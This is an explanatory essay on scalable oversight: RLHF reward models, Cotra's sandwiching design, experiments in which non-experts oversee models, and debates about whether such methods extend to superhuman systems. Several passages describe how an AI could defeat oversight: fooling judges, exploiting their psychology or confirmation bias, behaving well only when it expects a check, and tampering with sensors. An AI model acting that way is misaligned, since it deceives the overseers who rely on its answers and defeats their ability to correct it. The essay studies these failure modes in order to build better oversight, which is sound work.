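# Training AI on the judgement of weaker humans: whether methods that experts can check still work on far more capable systems

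## How people train an AI that knows more than they do

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to keep human supervision accurate as AI systems become more capable than the people supervising them. It is needed because companies train these systems partly by having people read a model's answers and mark the better ones, and people can only mark what they can judge. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to study this problem before any system surpasses every expert. Researchers pick a subject on which a model could do better than one group of people and worse than another. The first group, the weak overseers, trains the model, and the second group, the expert checkers, grades the result without having taken part in the training. Cotra called the design sandwiching because the model's ability lies between those of the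 two groups.

### Training from human feedback

A large language model is first trained to predict the next word of a text. After this stage it can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong model that has had only this training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida and gambling legislation, and a note on the calendar for 2009.

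Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to bring human judgement into the training that follows. It has three steps. First, developers train the model on many questions with good answers, until it answers questions instead of continuing them. Second, the model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. Developers use a large collection of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a question and an answer and outputs a single number that is high if people would probably prefer that answer. Third, the answering model writes answers to many questions, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the answering model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

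The reward model learns from the comparisons through a formula for paired contests, the Bradley-Terry model. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two answers, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If the first answer scores 2.0 and the second 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the reward model gives an 82% chance that the person prefers the first. The reward model's training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. The penalty is small if the person chose the first answer and about eight times as large if they chose the second, in which case training moves the two scores closer together.

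The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both changes no prediction. A score therefore ranks an answer against its rivals but doesn't measure whether any of them is right. The data is also only comparative. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often just the better of those on offer, and in some comparisons every answer is wrong.

RLHF can still take a model past what its judges could write themselves, because telling a good answer from a bad one is usually easier than producing a good one. OpenAI researchers showed this in 2020 by training a model to write better summaries of Reddit posts than the posters had written. But the people rating those summaries could see which was better. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters cannot distinguish true answers from false ones, RLHF trains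 a model to sound truthful, whether or not its answers are true. Hiring more raters does not help if they all make the same mistake, because averaging their ratings does not remove it. Training raises a proxy reward, the predicted approval of a rater, which can rise while the quality of the answers stays the same or falls.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and code, developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program rather than a person checks the result. They also use other models to make some of the comparisons, though the leading companies do not publish what share. Human judgement matters most for tasks that no program can check.

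### Fuzzy tasks

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, plays better than any human and probably makes moves that top players could not recognise as good. Its training did not require anyone to recognise them, because the rules of Go determine who has won and the program learned from wins and losses. Cotra called a task "fuzzy" if no simple algorithm produces a score good enough to train on, so the score has to come from people. Giving health advice, summarising a text and telling a story are all fuzzy in this sense.

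In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) draw a similar line between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Success on a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, is verifiable and experts agree about it, while reasonable experts may disagree about a fuzzy one. They also make a distinction among fuzzy tasks that matters more for sandwiching. Whether a photograph contains a bus is a fuzzy question because it is hard to specify exactly what makes the answer right, yet almost anyone can supervise a model on it. The problem is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and there are many examples in the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists, for instance, widely accepted without evidence that light travelled through a medium called the aether.

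How hard a task is to supervise also depends on who supervises it. A bilingual reader can easily correct a French translation that someone who speaks only English can barely understand. Sandwiching uses this difference between people.

### How a model's knowledge can go unused

Cotra's main example was health advice from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Its training text contained so much about symptoms and remedies that it could plausibly give better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But when a user described an illness, GPT-3 continued the text as a random internet user might have. The training text also included outdated and debunked research and uninformed posts, and the task of predicting the next word does not favour sound material over these.

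Suppose that people without medical training now try to improve the model through RLHF. One answer recommends a test they have never heard of, and the other recommends rest and plenty of fluids in a warm, confident tone. If most of them pick the second, the reward model learns to score familiar advice highly, and the answering model learns to give it. The judges have then trained the model away from the better answer, though other training would still bring it out.

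*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gives a testable form to the idea that a model "knows" something it does not say. A model is capable of a task if a small or moderate intervention, such as further training on a moderate amount of good data, makes it perform well. It is misaligned on that task if it is capable but performs badly when simply asked to do it.

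Later evidence supports the health example. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors, and asked them which conditions might be relevant and what the patient should do. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to three language models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than a control group using whatever they would normally use at home. Part of the gap arose because people gave the models incomplete information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out some of the necessary details. Participants also often left a relevant condition out of their final answer after a model had mentioned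 it, which the models did in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from 2024, and the participants questioned them rather than training them, but the study still found that non-experts got far less out of the models than the models could produce.

### The sandwiching design

Bowman and colleagues turned Cotra's proposal into a protocol with three parties.

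| Party | Ability at the task | What it receives before the grading | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak overseers | Cannot do the task reliably, or judge answers to it, without assistance | The task, the model's answers and any tool free of expert help | Train or question the model until they have good reason to trust its answers |
| The model | Has most of the knowledge needed but does not apply it reliably | The overseers' questions, ratings and other training signals | Produces the answers |
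| Expert checkers | Can judge the answers and do so in good faith | Nothing from the weak overseers' work | Grade the finished result |

The weak overseers may use any technique they like, but they may not get help from the experts or use anything the experts wrote beforehand. This puts them in the position everyone would be in with a system that surpasses all experts, when there would be no textbook to consult. The rule also covers tools. If the overseers used a chatbot that clinicians had tuned to explain symptoms to novices, the clinicians' judgement would enter the training, and the experiment would show only that clinicians can supervise medical advice. Researchers can also leak knowledge by building something they know about the subject into the procedure. The model's original training text may include experts' writings, because the experiment tests whether novices can get that knowledge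 out of the model in a form they have reason to trust.

Cotra proposed several pairings in which experts first train a model and less expert people then try to match the result with a fresh copy. In one, expert software engineers train the model to write short functions that solve simple puzzles, and the second group cannot program. In another, on translation between English and French, the first group is fluent in both languages, while the second is fluent in one and barely knows the other, or has only a dictionary. (Read strictly, the ban on experts' written material would rule out the dictionary.) A third pairs specialists in economics or physics with people who know very little about either.

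Success means that the copy trained by weak overseers performs about as well as the copy trained under careful expert supervision. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) also measures a method by the performance gap between the two. Bowman and colleagues also require that the weak overseers end up with justified confidence in the answers. They describe the work as two loops. In the inner loop, the weak overseers keep revising until they are satisfied, and then the experts grade the result. In the outer loop, the researchers change the method and start over. The outer loop also lets expert knowledge in, because researchers who try twenty methods and keep the one that the experts graded highest have used the experts to choose it. The eventual aim is therefore a method that succeeds on the first attempt across many tasks, with no expert verdict to correct it.

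Few experiments follow the whole design. Bowman and colleagues themselves relaxed it by letting participants talk to a model without training it, and by grading with the answer keys of existing tests instead of live experts. Michael and colleagues call their experiment a variant of sandwiching, although people played the part of the powerful AI. These debaters had read a short story and argued about it before judges who hadn't read it.

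A task suits the design only if researchers can grade the answers reliably and the model can beat the weak overseers. People who know more can do the grading, or the overseers themselves can once some restriction is lifted. To give the model the advantage, researchers can recruit people without training in the subject, or limit what the overseers may read and how long they have. Limits are simpler, but they imitate the oversight of a more capable system less closely, because a person who may see only part of a document is not in quite the same position as one who cannot understand it. Some overseers may still turn out to be stronger than the model. In a trial by Bowman and colleagues, one participant in each of the two groups of five outscored the model without any help, and the researchers left both participants out of the results.

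There must also be headroom, meaning that ordinary training on the overseers' ratings falls well short of what the model could do. The shortfall should come from misleading ratings, not from a model too weak for the task. The most informative case would be one where a larger model does no better. Finally, the researchers need a method, preferably a simple one, with some prospect of beating ordinary training. These requirements conflict. Suppose a model reads a long report while each overseer sees only a short snippet. Its answers are easy to grade, since other people can read the whole report. But many of the questions the model answers well can be settled from a single snippet, and the overseers hardly need a new method for those.

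Cotra also wanted a project to include an argument or a demonstration that a model ten or a hundred times larger would not need much more human effort.

### Help for the overseers

Without help, weak overseers would give the same ratings that caused the problem, so each experiment tests some form of assistance. The simplest is conversation with the model. Overseers ask it to explain technical terms or put its reasoning in plainer words, and they ask the same question in several ways to see whether the answers agree. But the explanations come from the same model as the answers, so they can be wrong in the same way.

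In critique, a model lists the faults in an answer, and the overseer uses that list when rating the answer. An overseer who would never have noticed that a piece of code fails on empty input may be able to confirm the fault after reading about it in the critique. Overseers also train the critic by rating its critiques. Recursive reward modelling extends this approach by using assistants to help people train the next assistant.

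Decomposition splits a question that is too hard to judge into easier parts. One person cannot quickly tell whether a summary of a long book is faithful, but many people can each compare one chapter with its summary, and others can check the full summary against the chapter summaries. This works only if people judge the parts correctly and the parts can then be combined. Bowkis and colleagues see the second condition as the unsolved one for AI safety research. The parts of a research programme share assumptions and methods, so their errors tend to occur together, and existing protocols have no good way to account for this.

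Debate sets two AI systems, or two copies of one, against each other before a judge who knows less than they do. In the version that Michael and colleagues used, each debater defends one of two possible answers to a question. The judge can question both debaters, estimates the probability of each answer after every round, and decides when to stop. If training rewards debaters for winning, making a false claim is risky because the opponent has the knowledge and incentive to expose it. This assumes that telling a lie is harder than refuting one, and where that is false, the same training makes debaters better at lying persuasively.

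Consultancy is the procedure that researchers compare debate against. A single AI argues for one answer, and the judge may question it. Researchers usually assign the answer, and half of the time they assign the wrong one, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50% of the time. Michael and colleagues describe this as a worst-case variant of RLHF, in which one non-expert faces one unreliable expert and the setup forces dishonesty that might develop only gradually in ordinary use. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) adds double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer side by side but the two speakers never reply to each other. Researchers can compare it with debate to measure what refutation contributes.

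In assigned consultancy, the AI defends the wrong answer half of the time, which an ordinary assistant does not do. A method can therefore beat assigned consultancy without improving on simply asking the AI. Open consultancy lets the AI choose which answer to defend. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), the consultant chose correctly on 88%, 84% and 71% of questions in three families of tasks. A judge who always trusted it would have got the same scores, so open consultancy is a much harder baseline to beat. *Confirmation bias* (2025) recommends that future experiments consider including it.

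*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using these methods in production.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, researchers give 200 tax law questions, each with two possible answers, to people with no legal training. They get 100 right, about what guessing would give. The same people then use a method such as critique to train a model, which gets 150 right. Tax lawyers working alone get 180. The researchers grade all the answers against a key written by a panel of senior tax lawyers, who had unlimited time and no contact with the novices.

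The novices alone therefore score 50%, the novices with the method 75% and the experts 90%. The method closes 25 of the 40 points between novices and experts, or 62.5% of the gap. With 200 questions, the margin of error around 75% is about six points either way, so luck does not explain the gain. The novices could only guess at tax law, but they have trained a model that answers most of the questions correctly, judged by the panel's key.

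It is less clear how much the method contributed. If the model already gave 144 correct answers before the novices began working with it, the method added six, and the novices could have done almost as well by copying its answers. A proper experiment includes that starting score and the score of a model that the novices trained by plain RLHF.

The novices also can't tell which 50 answers are wrong. Only the panel could identify them, and anyone who wants to rely on the model would need to know whether those errors are scattered or concentrated on questions where the wrong answer sounds better. If a model understood tax law better than the panel, the grading itself would fail, because the answer key would count some of the model's best answers as mistakes. The experiment includes no such model. Cotra expects that a method with this kind of record would probably keep working on one, but that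 expectation is based on an argument rather than on the 75%.

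## The claim that a method tested on weaker people will keep working

Cotra made this argument in an appendix to her 2021 post. She asked what researchers could do once a model surpassed every human at a fuzzy task, such as picking stocks. Nobody could then train a second copy under expert supervision to find out how good the first should be. She started by assuming that methods that had worked in sandwiching experiments "stand a good chance of just continuing to work".

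### Three premises

The claim depends on the researchers having kept the experts' knowledge out of the tools that the weak overseers used. If they did, the experts graded the model but had no influence on its training. Novices who trained a model on tax law would have produced the same model if tax lawyers didn't exist, though nobody could have graded it. So when a model overtakes the best lawyers and nobody can grade it any more, the training procedure still has everything it used before.

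The method must also have worked in several domains. If it had worked only on tax law, it might depend on some peculiarity of the subject, such as most answers tracing back to a written rule. Success in programming and translation would make that less likely.

Finally, the claim requires similar tools to have worked for people of different ability levels. Suppose overseers who score 50%, 65% and 80% on their own all train the model to about 90%. Their own knowledge would then seem to matter little, and the best human expert would look like one more overseer who knows less than the model. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Julian Michael called sandwiching the "dominant paradigm" for measuring progress. In his account, raising non-experts to expert level stands in for raising people above human level. The idea is older than Cotra's post, and *Confirmation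 bias* traces it to a 2019 paper by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell.

If all this held, Cotra saw "no particular reason" for the method to fail when models went from slightly less capable than the best humans to slightly more capable. Researchers might then be able to do most of the development work while experts could still check it.

The argument applies only to domains where the experts' judgement is worth reproducing. Cotra expected moral advice to need much the same techniques as medical advice, because in both cases the difficulty is that the people evaluating an answer may not be able to tell what is going on. One reader of her post disagreed, giving the example of untrained overseers who mostly opposed abortion and chosen experts who mostly supported it. The reader asked why anyone would want a method that turned the overseers' feedback into the experts' answers.

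### A short step and a long one

The word "slightly" limits the claim considerably. Cotra eventually wanted to supervise models more capable than nearly all humans in nearly all domains, and she did not say that success with models slightly better than the best experts would show this was possible. She expected that people would find it too hard even to tell whether much stronger models' results were acceptable, because those models could tamper with the cameras and sensors people use to measure the results.

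She was also unsure whether any single method could work at every scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who commented on a draft of the post in March 2021, was sure that nobody would find one in time. He wrote that a textbook from the future might contain a simple method that works, but that machine learning had taken decades to replace one basic component of neural networks with a better one. A reader of the published comments thought this was too strong, because even if an insight takes decades on average and only years remain, there may still be a 10 to 20% chance that someone has it in time.

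In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued that people do not have to align a superintelligence themselves. They need a model that is about as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do the rest. Because alignment research is their own field, they could read and understand the model's work. Leike called current alignment work "easy mode" because people can still understand what the models are doing, and he expected that many methods would no longer work the same way once they could not. He also reported that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although its scalable oversight research had focused on them for much of 2025.

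Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that the successes in alignment up to then had come from cases where people could read a record of what a model did, see what was wrong, correct the training and try again. He considered them weak evidence about cases where nobody can see the mistake. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes giving overseers more computing power and having capable systems debate each other as common approaches, but adds that these "might not scale to superhuman systems".

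Results from sandwiching experiments may not carry over even to tasks slightly beyond the best experts. A reader's comment below *Alignment is not solved* argues that people who prove a theorem usually also write it up so that others can follow, and a model trained on such texts learns how correct work and clear explanation go together. No such texts exist for work beyond the best experts, so the model's explanations of that work depend more on what people happen to prefer. If that is right, a model can explain tax law to novices partly because lawyers have been explaining it to clients and students for centuries. Every sandwiching experiment takes place where this material exists, so adding more domains or more levels of overseer would not reveal how much the method relies on it.

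### Yudkowsky's conditions

Yudkowsky replied to Cotra's starting assumption, which he called the kind of thought that people must hedge very carefully "on pain of undignified planetary extinction". He then asked three questions about conditions that might hold during an experiment but not afterwards. Did the researchers keep the AI below the level at which it could model human psychology in detail? Did they apply only a small amount of optimisation power? Did they train and test in the same environment, when a smarter system would change the environment between training and testing? He ended the list with "And so on and so on", so he did not think it was complete.

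An AI that searches for answers may find some that fool people. In an earlier comment on the sandwiching proposal itself, Yudkowsky saw it as a possible test of whether a method prevents this. Researchers could build a system that does not fool easily fooled people, and have people who are harder to fool check its answers while it is still too weak to fool them. The check works only under two more conditions, that the researchers don't try too many times and that the system does not anticipate the checkers.

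| Condition during the experiment | How the method could fail without it | Where Yudkowsky raised it |
|---|---|---|
| The system cannot model human psychology in detail | It works out which wrong answers a particular judge will accept | Reply to Cotra's assumption |
| Training applies little optimisation power | A wider search finds answers that the judge badly overrates | Reply to Cotra's assumption |
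| The environment is the same in training and testing | The system changes the world and meets situations unlike those it trained on | Reply to Cotra's assumption |
| The system does not anticipate the expert checkers | It answers well because it expects a check, and stops when there is none | Comment on sandwiching |
| The researchers do not try too many times | They end up with a method that passed by luck or by fooling the experts too | Comment on sandwiching |

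This set of five combines the two comments. Yudkowsky wrote that authors should name "five stability conditions" that held inside their experiment and might be necessary, but he did not list five himself. He also left the resulting failures mostly implicit. Others have since described some of them more fully. For instance, Bowkis and colleagues expect optimisation to concentrate an AI research agent's errors where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

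The conditions of psychology, optimisation and environment determine whether a real success will carry over to a later system. The other two can mean that there was no real success to begin with. Suppose researchers test twenty useless methods, each with a 5% chance of passing the expert check by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If they report only the method that passed, readers learn almost nothing about whether it works. Anticipation is harder to deal with, because a system that behaves well only when it expects experts to look would pass an honest test every time.

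Yudkowsky still said it was not useless to look for ways of turning unreliable human answers into better ones that smarter humans could check. He objected to researchers believing that such a result had solved the whole alignment problem, without listing the conditions it might depend on. He agreed with Cotra that it would help to meet serious problems while models are still too weak to cause a catastrophe. If he saw a proposal as good as OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries and Open Philanthropy was not funding it, he would write to other funders, or possibly have MIRI pay for it. He preferred research into where a model stores its medical knowledge and how to make the model use it over methods that treat the model as a black box.

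### The inference in symbols

Let S(c, k, D) stand for the claim that a method succeeds: weak overseers get a system of capability c to answer about as well as it is able to, when training applies optimisation power k and the questions come from environment D. A sandwiching experiment provides evidence for one claim of this form. People who later rely on the method need another, S(c′, k′, D′), for a more capable system that they optimise harder and use in a changed world. The dispute is about the fact that

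S(c, k, D) does not by itself imply S(c′, k′, D′)

The definition deliberately leaves out experts. The gap between non-expert and expert supervision is a usable measure only while the experts know more than the system. Once they don't, expert supervision no longer shows the best the system can do, and a gap of zero might mean only that experts and non-experts are failing equally.

An extra premise would license the step, namely that none of the changes from c, k and D to c′, k′ and D′ turns success into failure. For capability alone, a simple version puts a limit on how fast the method gets worse. Let g(c) be the system's shortfall, in percentage points, below the best it could do. If each added unit of capability increases the shortfall by at most L points, then after n units

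g(c + n) ≤ g(c) + nL

In an invented case where the shortfall is 5 points and L is 2, the shortfall one unit further on is at most 7 points, which most people would accept. Twenty units further on, it could be as high as 45. A premise that strongly supports Cotra's short step can therefore give very little support for the long one, and repeating the short step twenty times does not help unless someone measures the shortfall again along the way.

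A threshold would make even the short step unreliable. If the shortfall stays at 5 points until the system can model its judges in detail and then jumps to 60, every experiment below that level will show only the 5-point shortfall. Yudkowsky's condition about psychology describes such a threshold. Nobody knows whether it coincides with the level of the best human experts at tax law or anything else, so a system might cross it long before or long after the experts lose the ability to check its work.

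Cotra's evidence addresses a slightly different question, because it comes from people of several ability levels overseeing a system that can stay the same. Applying it to more capable systems assumes that success depends on the gap in ability between system and overseer, so that a novice supervising an expert-level system is in the same position as an expert supervising a superhuman one. That may be roughly true when the overseer lacks knowledge. It is less plausible for the system's ability to model people, since a system without that ability cannot manipulate anyone, even if it answers tax questions far better than a novice.

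The three quantities also tend to change together. A more capable system has more effect on the world, so increasing c′ also changes D′. Researchers can vary the quantities one at a time in a laboratory, but users will face all the changes at once.

### Who has to supply the missing premise

Cotra wrote that she saw no particular reason for a method to stop working, which left it to doubters to give one. She had considered a stricter standard. Paul Christiano, whose theoretical work on alignment influenced hers, was looking for methods that had no plausible way of failing. Cotra described him as assuming that a method was unsafe unless there was an argument in advance that it was safe. She thought that standard was probably impossible to meet, and that something less strict might work fine, depending on how models learn.

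Yudkowsky argued that whoever reports a success should say which conditions of their experiment the result might depend on, since they know what those conditions were. This reflects a deeper disagreement about what to expect by default. Cotra called it "pessimal" to assume that a model will always generalise from its training in the worst way for people. Yudkowsky replied that the word aptly described humanity's entire experience with machine learning, unless generalising means only getting one more example of the same kind right. Cotra answered that many machine learning researchers see plenty of human-like generalisation in neural networks. She did not find their arguments very compelling, and remained undecided.

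Cotra's default is reasonable for a short step, provided that someone will notice if it turns out wrong. On the long step there may be nobody who can notice, and the lack of a known reason for failure is then weak evidence that the method will keep working, especially since Yudkowsky has suggested several such reasons. Writing down the conditions takes authors very little effort and replaces an argument about defaults with separate questions, some of which experiments can answer.

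*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, does roughly what he asked for. It states what would have to be true for debate to give a superhuman system the right training signal, rather than extrapolating from a test. Training must explore the possible arguments well enough, someone must solve the problem of obfuscated arguments (long arguments with a flaw that neither debater can find), and the human input must be good. Even if these conditions hold, the paper claims that debate is enough only for low-stakes uses, where no single mistake is a disaster, and only if training continues while the system is in use. Several of these conditions are still research problems, and the sketch shows how much the premise has to include when it is made explicit.

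People could also try to preserve a condition that the method depends on, instead of proving that the method works without it. Yudkowsky suggested that the best system to build would be superhuman at engineering but worse than humans at modelling and manipulating people, if that is possible at all. Cotra agreed that this could be really good and added it to her post as a footnote.

### Whether any method will pass

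Both sides so far have assumed that some method will do well in sandwiching experiments. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, doubted that any would. In a comment on Cotra's post, he gave an 80% probability that, without major conceptual progress on alignment, nobody could solve the sandwiching problem in a way that carries over between domains.

Wentworth thought the most likely failure was "you get what you can measure", where a system looks good to its human supervisors without being good. He expected any project that judged its success purely by human feedback to be useless at best. Worse, it would probably produce the most impressive demonstrations, because its outputs had been selected to impress people. He liked sandwiching because it addresses this problem directly, and called it the most promising part of the post. But he predicted that many researchers would miss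 the requirement that makes it hard, which is to keep experts and their data completely out of the training. Cotra agreed that she should have stressed this more.

Cotra conceded that Wentworth might be right about the need for conceptual progress, and hoped that attempts at sandwiching would help bring it about. They differed on how hard the problem is. Cotra said that few people had worked on it, so it could be anywhere from pretty easy to very hard. Wentworth answered that people have faced it for centuries. For example, he said, when a business owner who knows no law hires a lawyer who doesn't know what she wants, the contract usually comes out worse than one written by an owner who is also a legal expert. He had seen the same thing with product designers who could not program and customers who knew nothing about mortgages.

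The examples are good evidence that ordinary conversation with an expert does not close the gap. They are weaker evidence about AI, because a business owner cannot have a lawyer answer a thousand questions for almost nothing, or set two copies of the same lawyer to argue against each other. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, similarly argued in the discussion that an owner who could study the relevant law for a year might do as well as the expert, and that a large team of AI assistants might stand in for that year of study. Wentworth observed that this assumes problems can be split into parts, and the reply was that it does, at least for judging how good a proposed action is. Anyone who relies on such a method also needs this assumption to hold, whether the AI is at expert level or superhuman.

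Cotra later published a post about how naive training methods could lead to an AI takeover, and a reader asked whether she had given up on her earlier proposal. She replied that she was still fairly optimistic about sandwiching. The post had deliberately considered naive methods, but she thought carefully constructed versions of debate or recursive reward modelling could make a significant difference, and sandwiching was a way to test them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025, she described the choice people face after such tests, between checking everything an AI produces, which slows their work, and no longer checking, which gives the AI the power to take over. She called finding a set-up in which people can feel good about relying on the outputs "a crucial step to figure out".

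## Experiments in which non-experts try to match experts

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues ran the first test of Cotra's proposal, using a simple version of it. They asked whether people who chat with an unreliable model can answer hard questions better than either could alone. Their model was far weaker than current ones, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. But later studies reused the tasks, and one reexamined the original conversations and found a less encouraging explanation for the result.

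### Chatting with an unreliable model

The questions came from two existing tests, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU consists largely of multiple-choice questions from practice exams for school, university and professional qualifications, and many need specialist knowledge. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words. An educated adult can answer its questions after reading the story, which takes 15 to 30 minutes, so the researchers gave participants only five minutes. The model, an assistant trained with RLHF, received the full text.

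Participants could ask the model anything and reset the conversation to see whether it gave the same answer again. They answered 100 questions with the model's help and another 100 without it. The scores below exclude the two participants who scored higher than the model without its help.

| | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
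| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The model's help closed 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on MMLU, and 63% on QuALITY. However, no experts took part. The expert score for MMLU is the test creators' estimate of what a committee of experts would score, and the one for QuALITY comes from people who read the stories without a time limit.

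On MMLU, participants learned to trust the model on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked it for definitions before showing it the question, so that an early wrong answer would not influence them. Others asked it whether each of the four options was true or false, resetting it between questions. The model often accepted corrections, which helped when the participant was right, but it also accepted participants' misunderstandings.

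Bowman and colleagues had said that weak overseers should end up with justified confidence, but the results on this were poorer. When the four MMLU participants' combined vote gave an answer 99% confidence, that answer was right 81% of the time. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which nobody could provide when overseeing a system that surpasses all experts. This feedback probably made little difference to the scores, since participants improved by less than one percentage point on average between the first and second halves of their work.

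### Answering when you know and deferring when you don't

Gabriel Recchia and colleagues obtained the records of these conversations for *Confirmation bias*. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one. They did best on questions where they sent no messages. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

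Longer conversations did not go better, though one might have expected them to if cross-examining the model had produced most of the gain. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may instead have answered a question themselves when they knew the answer, and otherwise accepted the model's answer. The message counts fit this strategy but don't prove that participants used it, because hard questions lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes.

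A rough calculation shows how well the strategy could have worked. Suppose a participant knows a share k of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest. A score of 57.2% alone then implies that k is about 43%. If the model is right on a share m of the questions the participant doesn't know, the pair scores

k + (1 − k)m

With m at 57.2%, the model's own overall score, this comes to 75.6%. The participants scored 75.4%. The match is this close partly by luck. The model was probably worse than average on the questions people didn't know, and people are sometimes wrong about what they know, so participants may also have done some real checking. But they could have scored about this well without being able to tell the model's good answers from its bad ones.

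The formula also shows why the strategy stops providing oversight as models improve. If the model is equally accurate on all questions, the strategy beats copying the model's answers by k(1 − m), the share of questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong. With k at 43%, that advantage is 18 percentage points when the model is right 57% of the time, and two points when it is right 95% of the time. The advantage disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person knows, even if it still gets others wrong. The person accepts all of those wrong answers, and would also accept every lie from a model that lied only about things the person didn't know.

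This strategy was little use on QuALITY, because the stories were unfamiliar and five minutes was too short to read one. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages, whether their answer was right or wrong. They asked the model for a quotation that contained the answer and then looked for it in the story, or searched the text for a distinctive word from the model's reply. Having the model find a passage for a person to check is much closer to what scalable oversight is meant to achieve, though it depended on having the story on the screen.

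### Checking a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, on subjects that participants would know little about: contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers. Experts in each subject helped write the questions and verified the answers.

The first experiment had 192 participants, recruited online, who answered four questions each. They got 55% right on their own, barely better than guessing. They then discussed the questions with GPT-3.5, using strategies that Bowman's participants had recommended, and their score rose to 71%. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model, asked directly, got three out of every four right, so participants would have scored 75% by copying its first answer.

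Before the conversation, half of the participants also read a case that the model had written for each of the two answers. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, but the difference was not significant in the planned tests. They did better on the questions that the model got wrong, which matter most for oversight. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

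In 72 cases, a participant ended up with the right answer although the model's first answer had been wrong. In 20 of them, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. Recchia and colleagues doubt that this would work on a model with consistent but mistaken views, or on one that deceives people competently, because there might be no contradictions to find.

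The second experiment gave people more time and let them consult other sources. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, at $17.50 a question. For each question, participants moved a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and adjusted the slider. Next they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final probability. Half of them also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to look up when checking its answer.

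GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants with the guidance scored 73% and those without it 74%, so again neither group did better than they would have by copying the model. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answers lowered anyone's score, but some non-experts could do much better than the model.

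On average, participants became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less in those cases, so the research had some value. Many took finding no contradiction as support. One participant, who had found nothing against a wrong answer, wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

Participants became more confident in wrong answers after doing research. This happened even among the last 39 participants, who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer. It is an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. This bias causes systematic errors in oversight because it pulls overseers towards whatever the model said.

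Better guidance might have helped. In the 12 cases where GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts judged only 39% of its suggested questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Both experiments also used very simple forms of help and models that are now old. But the results are consistent with a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments on people working with AI, which Recchia and colleagues cite. In those experiments, people and AI together usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people at the task, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

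### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

Debate might reduce this bias, because the judge hears a case for each answer. But in two studies published in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard QuALITY questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these short debates with later, more successful ones in which the debaters had a source text that the judge could not see.

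Michael and colleagues ran the first of these experiments. Most of their 19 participants were student debaters at New York University, who took turns as debaters and judges. They debated QuALITY questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but every reader with unlimited time got right. Because the stories are fictional, judges knew almost nothing at the start, and in 91% of debates their initial confidence in either answer was within five percentage points of 50%. Debaters could show judges short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine.

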